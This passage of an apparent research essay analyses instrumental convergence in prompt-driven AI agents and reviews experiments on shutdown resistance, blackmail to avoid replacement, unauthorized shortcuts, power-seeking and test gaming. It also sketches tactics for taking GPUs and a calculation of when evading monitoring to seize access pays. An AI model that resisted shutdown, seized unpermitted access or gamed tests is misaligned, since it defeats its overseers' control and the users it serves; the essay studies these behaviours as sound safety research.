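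The same thing happens with X, Y and Z. If we divide X into three versions that differ only in some irrelevant detail and give each its own random score, continuing is best for 2/5 of reward functions instead of 2/3. With 18 versions of X, the share is 2/20, or 10 per cent, the same as when people chose the tasks. Only our description of the agent's situation has changed. Turner and colleagues could reply that a running agent can make more of the differences that goals are likely to concern than one that is off or dreaming. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents have, and counting reward functions was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

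Thorstad's last challenge is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so facts about permuted rewards have no influence on it. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her, and scores the two outcomes 1 and −100. Exchanging the scores would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, if training gives a system even a moderate understanding of morality and some motivation to act on it, we can't infer that it was lucky to end up willing to shut down.

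This is a strong objection to treating every permutation as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem addresses part of it by counting only rewards that fit the training data, though developers may also have other reasons to expect a particular goal. The objection is weaker for objectives that come from a prompt. Exchanging Thorstad's scores would have taken a different upbringing, but a new prompt can reverse an agent's ranking of X and Y. Users write new prompts all the time, so such an agent's goals are often permuted, and how often depends on the users. How far a prompt can also exchange the agent's equivalent of helping and robbing depends on what its training has fixed.

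## The five premises when the goal comes with the task

A new prompt can reverse an agent's goal, but it does not change the agent's weights, so most of its habits in choosing means stay the same. The original argument did not have to separate the goal from the choice of means, because a fixed utility function covers both the goal and everything that counts against a way of reaching it. When the goal comes with the task, each of the five premises needs its own support.

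### Usefulness

The usefulness premise is a claim about the world, so it doesn't depend on how the agent got its objective. An administrator's password helps repair a broken program whether the agent has cared about the program for years or first heard of it a minute ago. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that even a program that aims only to win a single game of chess has a reason to avoid being shut down until the game ends.

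But the agent needs to preserve different things. If the program that runs a language model's commands crashes halfway through a task but has saved its notes, another copy of the model can read them and finish the job. The notes matter more to the task than any one running process. A developer's plan to delete the weights next month makes no difference to a task that ends today.

Bostrom states the premise in terms of raising the chance that an agent realizes its goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the whole argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts support dangerous instrumental convergence. This problem applies to both lasting and task-supplied objectives, but a task often makes the probability account easy to apply. For example, one can run a set of tests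 with and without database access to see whether access raises the chance that they pass.

Usefulness alone does not predict behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies Bostrom's thesis to self-preservation and concludes that the thesis needs substantial additional assumptions to support serious worries about AI systems resisting shutdown. The other four premises are one way to state such assumptions.

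### Planning

Carlsmith notes that a model can write a decent plan without choosing its words for their consequences, so a written plan is poor evidence that planning drives what the model does. Better evidence comes from agents that meet an obstacle and find another way to the same result. But this doesn't show which obstacles an agent will plan around. A trained agent compares only the actions that come up in its reasoning, whereas an expected-utility maximizer compares all the actions available to it.

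*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue on LessWrong, is about how far a system's planning extends. "Consequentialism" here means choosing actions for their results. One of the two writers, Matt, distinguishes a system that pursues one fixed goal in every context from a system that can pursue goals but whose goal, if any, depends on the context. He thinks high capability requires only context-dependent goals, and that a fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous. The other writer thinks high capability brings long-term goals that stay the same across contexts.

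They test their views on an imagined AI that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning. To do so, it must break its objective into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. Suppose it runs short of computing power and learns that another server has spare GPUs. It could search for credentials, ask people for access, trick them into giving it, or exploit a flaw in a program it is allowed to run, trying the next method whenever one failed. The question is whether a system that can do the research would also go after the GPUs in this way.

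Matt thinks a system could fully understand how to take over the GPUs and still not use that knowledge in its planning, because it may plan over only part of what it knows. For example, it might search ahead to choose chess moves but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. Matt imagines a system that learned from human examples to combine human-like tactics in new ways. It would have no rule against taking GPUs, but the idea would not be part of its repertoire.

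His opponent replies that research consists largely of noticing that something is missing, working out how to get it, and using it. A system that does this well has practised it in thousands of settings, and a shortage of GPUs is just another case. The opponent claims that any genuinely novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the system's training than the GPU plan does. Matt has no refutation ready. Both accept that "different" needs a better definition, because what matters is which situations the training process treats as alike, and these can be surprising. Matt's example is a language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name.

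The opponent's argument is convincing for ordinary obstacles, such as a missing file or an unfamiliar data format. But while developers reward a system for getting around a missing file, they may penalize it for getting around a refusal of permission. The system might learn to treat refusals differently from missing files, or it might learn to treat them the same way, and its success at research does not tell us which. The planning premise therefore still holds for the kinds of action where we have seen an agent overcome new obstacles, but it needs separate evidence for forbidden actions.

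### Persistence

An agent holds a task-supplied objective only until the task ends, so power gained in the third step of a ten-step task is useful to it for seven more steps. Plans to gain power that extend past the task depend on something that outlasts the prompt.

A lasting disposition to pursue whatever objective comes next is easy to confuse with a lasting goal. A lawyer who argues as well as she can for whichever client has hired her will do the same next year, but this gives her no reason to weaken today's case to be better placed for future clients. A lawyer who wants to win as many cases as possible over her career does have such a reason. The same difference separates a model that carries out its present instruction from one that aims to have as many instructions as possible carried out.

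A lasting disposition makes the incentive recur. Each prompt gives a copy of the model an objective that more access might help it achieve, and every copy chooses means in much the same way. If the model seeks extra access under certain conditions today, it will probably do so under the same conditions tomorrow. But no copy has a reason to sacrifice its own task for later tasks.

Power can still outlast the objective for which an agent sought it. Suppose that in 1 per cent of its tasks, an agent acquires access it should not have and saves the credentials in a shared folder, and nobody revokes them. After 100 tasks, the chance that the folder contains at least one set of credentials is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A later copy with a different objective could use these credentials for access it never sought. This looks like the accumulation of resources that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted,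 but no single plan directs it, and the operator can stop it by withdrawing all access at the end of each task.

Another reason to expect persistence, according to Matt's opponent, is that context-dependent goals may be unstable when a system reflects on them. On this view, a system that examined its own conduct over a long project would notice conflicts between the goals it pursued in different contexts and settle on something more unified. The two writers never fully debated this claim. A commenter hoped for a middle ground, an agent that plans well enough to be useful but doesn't spontaneously notice and resolve conflicts in how people have asked it to behave, such as an accountant who works for the Nazis for forty years and thinks only about accounting. Someone replied that this was unconvincing because hard problems force people to re-examine their strategies. The commenter answered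 that re-examination could stop at a certain level, so that the agent reconsiders its experiments but not its goals.

In most current tasks, whatever a model concludes about its goals is lost when the text is discarded, unless the conclusion gets into saved notes or later training. An agent that works for months with a permanent memory could carry such conclusions forward. The persistence premise therefore holds within a task, but beyond the task it requires either a lasting goal from training or some process that produces one.

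### Protecting an objective that will expire

The change affects goal preservation more than any other item on Bostrom's list. An agent working on a task has the usual reason to keep its objective until the task ends. For example, if it adopted an instruction on a web page to do something else, it would fail at its own job. Developers want it to resist such instructions. It also has a reason to mention its objective when it summarizes a long record of its work.

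Whether an agent has any reason to preserve its objective beyond the end of a session depends on whether the objective itself expires then. If the objective is to find the cheapest flight before noon, nothing that happens after noon can affect its success, so the agent has no reason to keep it. But if the objective is to get a wall painted and the session ends at noon, the agent stops pursuing the objective while the wall may still need painting. Judged by the objective the agent has now, it would be better if something kept working toward that.

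Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that an agent in this position must preserve its goal to be rational. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis appeals only to means-rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls "instrumental rationality". Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to goals that it has. They argue that before an agent abandons a goal, it has not yet failed to take the means to it, and afterwards it need not take them because the goal is no longer its own. They conclude that the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

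A critic tests this on a simplified version of one of the paper's own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still has the goal and is giving up something necessary for it. The paper replies that an agent normally should not deprive itself of means it will need later, but the goal itself is an exception, because Marian can't fail at the goal by abandoning it while she still has it. The critic answers that irrationality consists in neglecting necessary means, whether or not failure has already occurred.

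The critic's argument is stronger. If Marian neglected to buy the paint she needed for the second day, we would already call her irrational on the first day. The paper treats the goal differently from the paint because an agent can't fail at a goal it no longer has. That reason concerns the second day, so it doesn't answer the critic's complaint about the first.

Part of the dispute is about what a goal is. Another commenter compared two rules: an agent can score every later day by the goal it has now, or score each day by the goal it will have on that day. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips today and 10 tomorrow, or make 10 today and switch to wanting cakes. Under the first rule, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. Under the second, switching scores 10 plus the number of cakes, so the agent would switch if it could make more than 10 cakes. The commenter noted that agents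 using the second rule would want to change to goals that were very easy to achieve. Southan replied that the paper assumes neither rule, because abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything and only leaves nothing unsatisfied.

He also accepted that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. In the paper, he argues only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid abandoning the goal, and he makes no prediction about what agents will do. When a commenter suggested that AI systems may well come to judge the future by their present values, he found this plausible but pointed out that it relies on assumptions about particular kinds of AI. For predicting what an AI system will do, whether it judges the future this way matters more than whether abandoning a goal is irrational. An agentic planner compares predicted results with its present objective,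 so it will tend to count the loss of an unfinished objective against a plan. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, likewise finds a bias toward preserving desires, even if the agent's desires are random.

If the planning premise holds, we should expect the agent with the unpainted wall to use its last steps to leave notes, ask for more time or arrange for a later session to continue. All of this is welcome if the user allows it, but an agent that schedules its own continuation without permission is worrying.

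The user can also end a task early. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that anyone with the power to cancel a goal lowers its expected attainment, so an agent has an incentive to make cancellation less likely. This effect can be larger for longer tasks. If each step carries a 1 per cent chance that the user stops the work, a 10-step task runs to the end 90 per cent of the time and a 200-step task 13 per cent. The agent could respond by removing the person, making itself indispensable, influencing the person or complying, and Clark says the choice depends on how the drawbacks of these options compare. He claims only that the incentive exists and does not predict that agents will act on it. He also reports that Gallow's analysis gives no better than even odds that an agent will choose its own survival.

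Clark's result requires the agent to treat its objective as settled and not to regard a cancellation as evidence about the goal or as a correction of its own mistakes. These conditions fit a lasting utility function better than a request. If a user asks for a report and then says to stop, the person who defined the task is cancelling it, which is strong evidence of what the user wants. An agent has a reason to resist only if it pursues the original wording as though the user no longer had any say in it. Clark cites earlier work on off-switches according to which an agent that is uncertain of its objective will, under certain conditions, prefer to defer.

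### Scope

How much power is useful to an agent depends on its task. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task with a ten-minute limit. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but there may be no time to do it. He contrasts this with longer tasks, such as helping a company grow over the next five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

Suppose a 10-minute detour doubles an agent's working speed. If the agent has T minutes in total, it gets the equivalent of 2(T − 10) minutes of work, which exceeds T only if T is more than 20. On a ten-minute job, the detour leaves no time for the work. On a five-year project, even a two-year detour would be worthwhile, since three years at double speed equal six at the original speed. The dangerous agents Carlsmith has in mind pursue objectives over something like a month or more.

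A task's size matters as well as its length. If an agent already has a 0.99 chance of making a set of tests pass, more power can add at most 0.01 to that chance. Growing a company has no such ceiling, since there could always be more customers. An agent can still benefit from small acquisitions during a short task. A ten-minute job is too short to take over a data centre but long enough to use a password the agent has just found.

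Dividing a long project into short tasks doesn't necessarily reduce its scope. A company might start a new agent every Monday with the instruction to do whatever is best for growth over the next five years. Each agent lasts a week, but the goal persists because the company repeats the prompt. An agent that expects successors with the same goal might reasonably acquire something that only they will use. If the instruction is to write this week's sales report, that incentive disappears. Scope therefore varies from one assignment to the next, and people can often judge it from the wording before the agent starts.

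### Weighing: whether to seek extra access

The least settled of the five questions is whether the gain from power outweighs everything else. Suppose an agent has a 0.60 probability of finishing a job with the access it has permission to use. It could also try to get extra access without permission, which works with probability 0.9 and then raises its chance of finishing to 0.85. If the attempt fails, the agent gets caught and the job ends. Or it could ask the user for the extra access, which the user grants 70 per cent of the time, and carry on with the permitted access if the user refuses.

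| Route | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted access only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Extra access without permission | 0.9 × 0.85 | 0.765 |
| The same, when the detour uses up time | 0.9 × 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Asking the user first | 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.60 | 0.775 |

Leave asking aside for a moment. Let finishing the job be worth 1 to the agent. Let I be its inhibition, meaning how much it objects to taking access without permission, and let C be the cost to it of being caught, beyond losing the job. Both are in units of one finished job. Taking the access pays only if

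0.765 − I − 0.1 × C > 0.60, or I + 0.1 × C < 0.165

Extra access is useful here, so the usefulness premise holds, but it is worth at most 0.165 to the agent. An agent with no inhibition (I) will refrain if its aversion to being caught (C) exceeds the value of 1.65 finished jobs. If I is 0.1, a C of 0.65 is enough to stop it, and if I is above 0.165, it will refrain even when C is zero. If the detour takes up time and leaves only a 0.5 chance of finishing, the total is 0.45, which is below 0.60 even if I and C are both zero. The scope premise then fails, because there is no gain to weigh against I and C.

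Security can also change the outcome. Suppose better monitoring cuts the chance of obtaining the access from 0.9 to 0.75. The chance of finishing falls to 0.6375, and the condition becomes I + 0.25 × C < 0.0375. An agent with no inhibition and a C of 1 would have taken the access before and now refrains. These figures assume that a failed attempt ends the job. If the agent could go back to the permitted route after a failure, the unauthorized route would, at the original 0.9 chance of access, have a 0.825 chance of finishing, and the margin would widen to 0.225.

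In this example, even an agent with no inhibitions does better by asking for access than by taking it if the user agrees more than 66 per cent of the time. Each additional 10 percentage points of agreement add 0.025 to the chance of finishing by asking. At 50 per cent agreement, that chance is 0.725, only 0.04 lower than with unauthorized access. A quick and reliable way to request access can therefore remove the incentive to take it without permission, with no change to the agent's motives.

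A language model has no utility function that keeps I and C in proportion to the value of finishing. If pressure in the prompt to finish doubles that value while I and C stay the same, the limit rises from 0.165 to 0.33. An agent with an inhibition of 0.2 would then take access that it would normally refuse. A model also need not weigh anything numerically, because a strict rule against unauthorized access would exclude the option whatever the odds.

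*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a reason to expect restraint. It objects that scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to picture an agent as a single optimizer whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals. Living things have many values that are not fully consistent, and when one favours an extreme solution, the others tend to moderate it, which the paper regards as a source of robustness. It also observes that language models learn from texts that express very diverse human perspectives, and that their answers can imply different values depending on the prompt. Competing concerns could keep I well above zero, but if a model's values vary with its prompt, a concern that restrains it in one task may be absent in another.

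How training instils a restraint also matters, and *Context-dependent consequentialism* presents a disagreement about this. Matt imagines a research system whose trainers have a second model score its ideas for how closely they resemble the style of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He expects this to change which strategies the system considers, without adding anything to the goal by which it judges them. His opponent thinks such a habit would not last. After six months of work, the system might notice that it rarely comes up with certain ideas and deliberately look for them. If the style were part of its goal, the system would keep to it even after discovering that this made its research worse.

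The same applies to a restraint on taking unauthorized access. An agent that has simply never thought of unauthorized routes may discover them on a long and difficult task, because such tasks reward it for questioning its habits. The opponent accepts that an agent with a real constraint could be stable, but expects the right constraints to be as hard to instil as the right goals. Short tasks give an agent less opportunity to overcome a habit, so training that is adequate for an afternoon's work might not be adequate for a year's.

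### Whether a harmless task can be a problematic objective

The access example doesn't settle whether Carlsmith's 2021 hypothesis applies to the harmless tasks that users mostly assign. The hypothesis covers only systems that plan toward problematic objectives, so the answer depends on what we take the agent's objective to be.

On one reading, the objective is what the prompt asks for. Fixing a bug is then an unproblematic objective, and the hypothesis makes no prediction about an agent that uses a stolen password to do it. One would have to blame the agent's misbehaviour on its judgment about what the user allows, much as a trading program can pursue the right objective and lose money through a bad forecast. The comparison is strained, because the agent found an effective way to finish the job, and Carlsmith regards competent misbehaviour as the typical sign of a problem with objectives.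 This reading does cover malicious requests. If a user asks an agent to break into a bank, the assigned objective is one that the designers would reject.

On the other reading, the objective is the criterion by which the system chooses its actions, and the prompt is only one influence on that criterion. A user who asks for working tests wants the agent to use permitted means, but the agent may be choosing plans only by whether the tests pass. Its criterion is then problematic even though the request was harmless, just as hitting green blocks was a bad stand-in for racing the boat. This reading fits the 2021 report better, since Carlsmith treats objectives as whatever criteria a system uses to choose plans.

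Clark's argument applies to harmless goals even when the prompt is read literally. He considers an agent whose objective is human welfare, correctly specified. It could not sensibly destroy the people it is meant to benefit, but it could still try to make them less likely to overrule it, since this need not harm anyone. The argument therefore works without a flaw in the objective, but it requires an agent that has complete and consistent preferences and regards its objective as settled. This reintroduces much of what Carlsmith left out.

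The reading in terms of actual criteria predicts nothing if we infer the criterion from the misbehaviour itself. We need evidence about the criterion from situations where power plays no part. For example, an agent working on a project that contains no passwords might delete failing tests so that the test suite passes. That would show that its criterion omits limits the user took for granted, and it would give us grounds to predict that the agent may use a password if it later finds one.

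## Experiments on language models given a goal

Researchers can gather evidence of this kind by giving a language model a task in a simulated workplace and changing one feature of the situation at a time. The planning premise gains support if they change whether extra access or continued operation would help with the task and the model's behaviour changes to match. If they keep the benefit and add a rule or a supervisor, they learn what the model weighs against it.

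Models can also misbehave in such tests for reasons that have little to do with instrumental convergence. The instructions may be unclear, the scenario may read like a story in which the model has a role, or the model may infer that it is probably being tested and try to predict what the testers want. Each of these could explain the results of two much-discussed experiments from 2025, and researchers have tried to separate them in later experiments.

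### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each one. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down, so a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its work. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been told in advance to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

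Another group of researchers rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran five versions of it 1,000 times each. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Model told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Model told that allowing a shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
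| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Submitting answers early, saving work and looking through the files also counted as non-compliance, so the first figure doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. The researchers then tried the third and fourth versions on o3 and o4-mini, and neither model attempted to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. No resistance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and still saw some resistance, but when the second group tested Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own.

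The second group concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. The model had two conflicting orders, and its written reasoning showed it looking for a way to finish the maths. In 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer non-compliant runs after an advance warning, but 89 per cent of them included this speculation.

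The last row of the table is the most informative about persistence. Once the model had submitted its answers, a shutdown could no longer interfere with the task, and the model stopped resisting. We would expect this if its reason for resisting lasted only as long as the objective. In the third row, a clear order of precedence was enough to outweigh that reason.

A critic of the ambiguity explanation replied that it describes instrumental reasoning under another name, because the model recognizes that a shutdown would stop it from finishing and gives this less weight than a clear instruction. The critic added that an AI system could rediscover the value of avoiding shutdown in every new session, which would be about as risky as a lasting goal of survival. One of the researchers answered that if developers can set the goal for each session, they can also set constraints that override it. The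 experiment supports this answer for shutdown, but the instruction that worked mentioned shutdown by name, and a user can't list in advance every unwanted behaviour that might turn out to be useful for the goal.

### Resistance without an assigned goal

In its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where each model learned that the company was about to replace it and found damaging information about an executive. Many models tried to blackmail the executive. In some versions, the model had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's plans, so blackmail might have served that goal. In another version, Anthropic gave the model no explicit goal, removed the conflict, and told it that its replacement had the same goals and would perform better. Most models still tried blackmail.

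Instrumental convergence does not explain this last result well. As Bostrom argued, a program may have little reason to avoid shutdown if something with the same goals carries on. A model whose goal was to get the company's work done should therefore have accepted a replacement that would do it better. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so their shutdown must be bad. Others doubted that the replacement had the same goals, or stated that self-preservation was critical without giving a reason. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup. The models may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The result suggests that some models have tendencies that don't come from the task, but the experiment doesn't show which ones.

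Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out a further problem in *Propensity Inference*. Models seldom misbehave in the first version of a scenario, so researchers adjust it until they do, and Anthropic's team lists adjustments of this kind. Adjusting a scenario is a reasonable way to find a weakness in a model's safeguards. But if the scenario contains a threat to the model, researchers end up with wording that happened to produce misbehaviour with the threat in place. Almost any change to that scenario will probably reduce misbehaviour, so a drop after they remove the threat does not show that the model was trying to preserve itself.

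To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They built 11 scenarios in which a model can do something that people would disapprove of, such as withholding a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They then varied 12 features independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

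They called six of the features strategic, because these affect whether misbehaviour would be instrumentally rational:

- whether the prompt states a goal
- whether the AI's values conflict with those of the humans
- whether the AI is under threat
- whether people will review its actions
- whether misbehaviour would achieve its purpose
- whether the AI's reasoning is private

The other six features included instructions not to misbehave, instructions about acting independently, and the scenario's date. The researchers measured each feature's effect on the odds of misbehaviour, so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 33 to 50 per cent.

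The strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. The four features with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict of goals, instructions not to do things that humans would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. Neither a threat to the AI nor the prospect of success was among them. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, though models varied a good deal, and the strategic features as a whole did not become more influential as capability increased.

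This is good evidence that putting a goal in the prompt affects unsanctioned behaviour. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a planner should care a great deal about whether its action will succeed. The division into two groups is also a judgement call, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, they classify an instruction not to misbehave as non-strategic, but the weighing premise is about that sort of consideration.

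### Useful and useless shortcuts

A more direct test is to offer the same shortcut with and without a benefit. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Instrumental Choices* with seven office-like tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Every task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a team's online services running through a budget shortfall. It can reduce usage and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to save the results of a long computation before a cost-control system stops the computation, and the shortcut is to interfere with that system.

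The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, which the agent finds while exploring its workspace. This reduces the risk that the model is acting out a role suggested by the prompt. A program detects use of the shortcut from changes in the workspace, so the main results hardly depend on interpreting what the model wrote. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on eight versions of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs.

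The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these runs. The other eight models together took it in 2.2 per cent of their runs, including none by Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 runs. The table shows how many of the 86 runs occurred in each of the eight versions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the first and last rows, and the others follow from the total and the differences they report.

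| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with the agent under observation | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical success, with existential framing added | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
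| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two versions with a permitted shortcut are the most direct test of the restated claim. The agent has permission in both, so a difference in rules can't explain why the rate is 7.6 percentage points lower when the shortcut is useless. The models used the shortcut almost only when it would help with their task, as the planning premise predicts. However, the difference is only 16 runs, and these runs were not misaligned, since the agent was allowed to use the shortcut. Models took the shortcut in 17 of the 840 runs (2.0 per cent) where the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open.

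Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points. This fits the earlier calculation about unauthorized access. When the official route was open, models completed 98.9 per cent of the tasks, so the shortcut could add very little to their chance of success. When it was blocked, success depended almost entirely on the shortcut. Even then, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. Some of these agents clearly chose to stop. In one blocked run of the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1, a model from Z.ai, moved the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. Others among the 173 may not have known how to get around the obstacle, so we can't count all of those runs as refusals.

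Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference, but the official route was still open in those versions, so breaking the rules would have brought almost no benefit even if success mattered twice as much. The result therefore doesn't show that models ignore the value of finishing. Testing whether pressure makes a model more willing to break rules would require combining critical stakes with a blocked route, which none of the eight versions did.

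Unclear instructions explain only part of the behaviour. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points, but the largest increase came in a version with clear rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had three AI models review all 86 cases. The models found a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of them, and in the other three the detector seems to have reacted to harmless actions. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before breaking the rule. Human reviewers have not confirmed these figures, and the agent may have opened a policy without understanding it.

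Test awareness does not seem to explain much either. A search of all 1,680 transcripts found 11 clear cases in which a model mentioned that it might be in a test, and the model took the shortcut in only one. The search could not detect models that suspected a test without writing this down.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then repeated the blocked version of three tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18. The first reminded the agent to report obstacles instead of breaking rules, the second put the rule for that task in the prompt, and the third gave the agent an approved way to report an obstacle that counted as completing the job. With the third change, 14 of 18 runs ended in an accepted report. Like the quick way of asking for access in the earlier calculation, this change removes the reason to break the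 rule. But the reminder left that incentive in place and reduced shortcuts by the same amount, and 18 runs per condition are too few to tell which approach is better.

All of these tasks are short, and the agent starts each one afresh. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) comes a little closer to testing persistence. It puts seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gives them ten tasks in a row within one conversation. The model can see the names of all the tasks from the start, so access it gains during the first could help with the rest. An action counts as power-seeking if it goes beyond what the task requires, such as when a model asked to create an account for an auditor also gives itself permanent administrator rights. Some versions warn the model that it will be terminated if it passes fewer than 70 per cent of the tests.

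AI judges examined 2,800 tasks. The judges tended to be too strict, so Azarm and colleagues used human labels to correct their scores. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent across models. When the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, which shows that the method catches blatant cases. But the agent could complete the tasks without extra access, so the study doesn't cover cases where the agent needs it, which had the largest effect in *Instrumental Choices*.

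Azarm and colleagues found that models more often gamed the tests or resisted changes to their goals. Gaming the tests doesn't involve power, but like deleting failing tests in the earlier example, it is evidence of what a model is really aiming at.

### A key without a door

A model might also pursue something useful without having worked out that it is useful. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight OpenAI model. The model sees a text map of a maze and moves one square at a time toward a goal. In one version, a locked door blocks the way and the model has to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

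A second version had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. A third version had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key.

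The first version shows that the model can pursue an instrumental goal when the task needs one. The other two suggest that planning isn't the only reason it pursues keys. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the objective in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association.

Alternatively, the model may have planned correctly from a poor picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to reconstruct this picture from the activity inside the model's network. In mazes without keys, an average of 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been the real one, so many of its errors may come from bad information rather than bad planning. But an imprecise map should produce errors in various directions, and here three quarters of them pointed toward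 the key. The association is therefore the better explanation, although the effect is small, since 97 per cent of the model's moves in the version without a door were optimal.

The model's internal activity gave only limited evidence of long-range planning. A classifier using the activity after the model had reasoned about its move could predict that move 66 per cent of the time. The best classifier for longer sequences used the activity before reasoning and got five moves in a row right 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing, so the network holds some information about later moves. Arghal and colleagues could not reliably change the model's behaviour by editing this activity at a single layer, so it is uncertain how much the moves depend on it.

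A learned association can look like instrumental convergence when the thing the model pursues happens to be useful. For example, a model trained on many stories in which machines resist being switched off might resist without calculating whether this serves its task. Removing the benefit helps distinguish association from planning. In the terminal tasks, the models almost never used the shortcut once it was useless, which is evidence of planning. But the maze agent sometimes collected a useless key, and most models in Anthropic's scenario resisted replacement by a better system with the same goals. A learned association explains these two results at least as well as planning does. The same model could do both, so finding one in an experiment doesn't rule out the other.

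### What models write and what they do

In some experiments, a model describes what it would do instead of acting. InstrumentalEval has 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. A second model judges whether the first model's written answer proposes or endorses such behaviour. Some scenarios hint at the behaviour being tested. In one, the model plays an organizer of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and must describe its plans, including any steps that people might not notice.

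In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), Hoscilowicz added one of two short passages to the end of each scenario. The first encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The second told it to be transparent and accept being overridden, and forbade behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. Hoscilowicz tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the 30B Instruct version, which has about 30 billion weights and was further trained to follow instructions, the judge found instrumental behaviour in 81.69 per cent of answers with the first passage and 2.82 per cent with the second. For the 30B version without this further training, the figures were 60.00 and 25.35 per cent.

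The passages change what the prompt says about means but not the scenario's goal. The first is close to a request for the behaviour that the judge is meant to detect, so the high figure mainly shows that the model follows instructions. The low figure is more interesting because it shows that a sentence or two can outweigh whatever the scenario offers, as a clear order of precedence did in the shutdown experiment. Treating a prompt as the parameter in the retargeting theorem would also require this sensitivity to the prompt. The sensitivity is a risk too, as Hoscilowicz emphasizes, since anyone who can write the prompt can use the first passage. With one answer per scenario and an automatic judge, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

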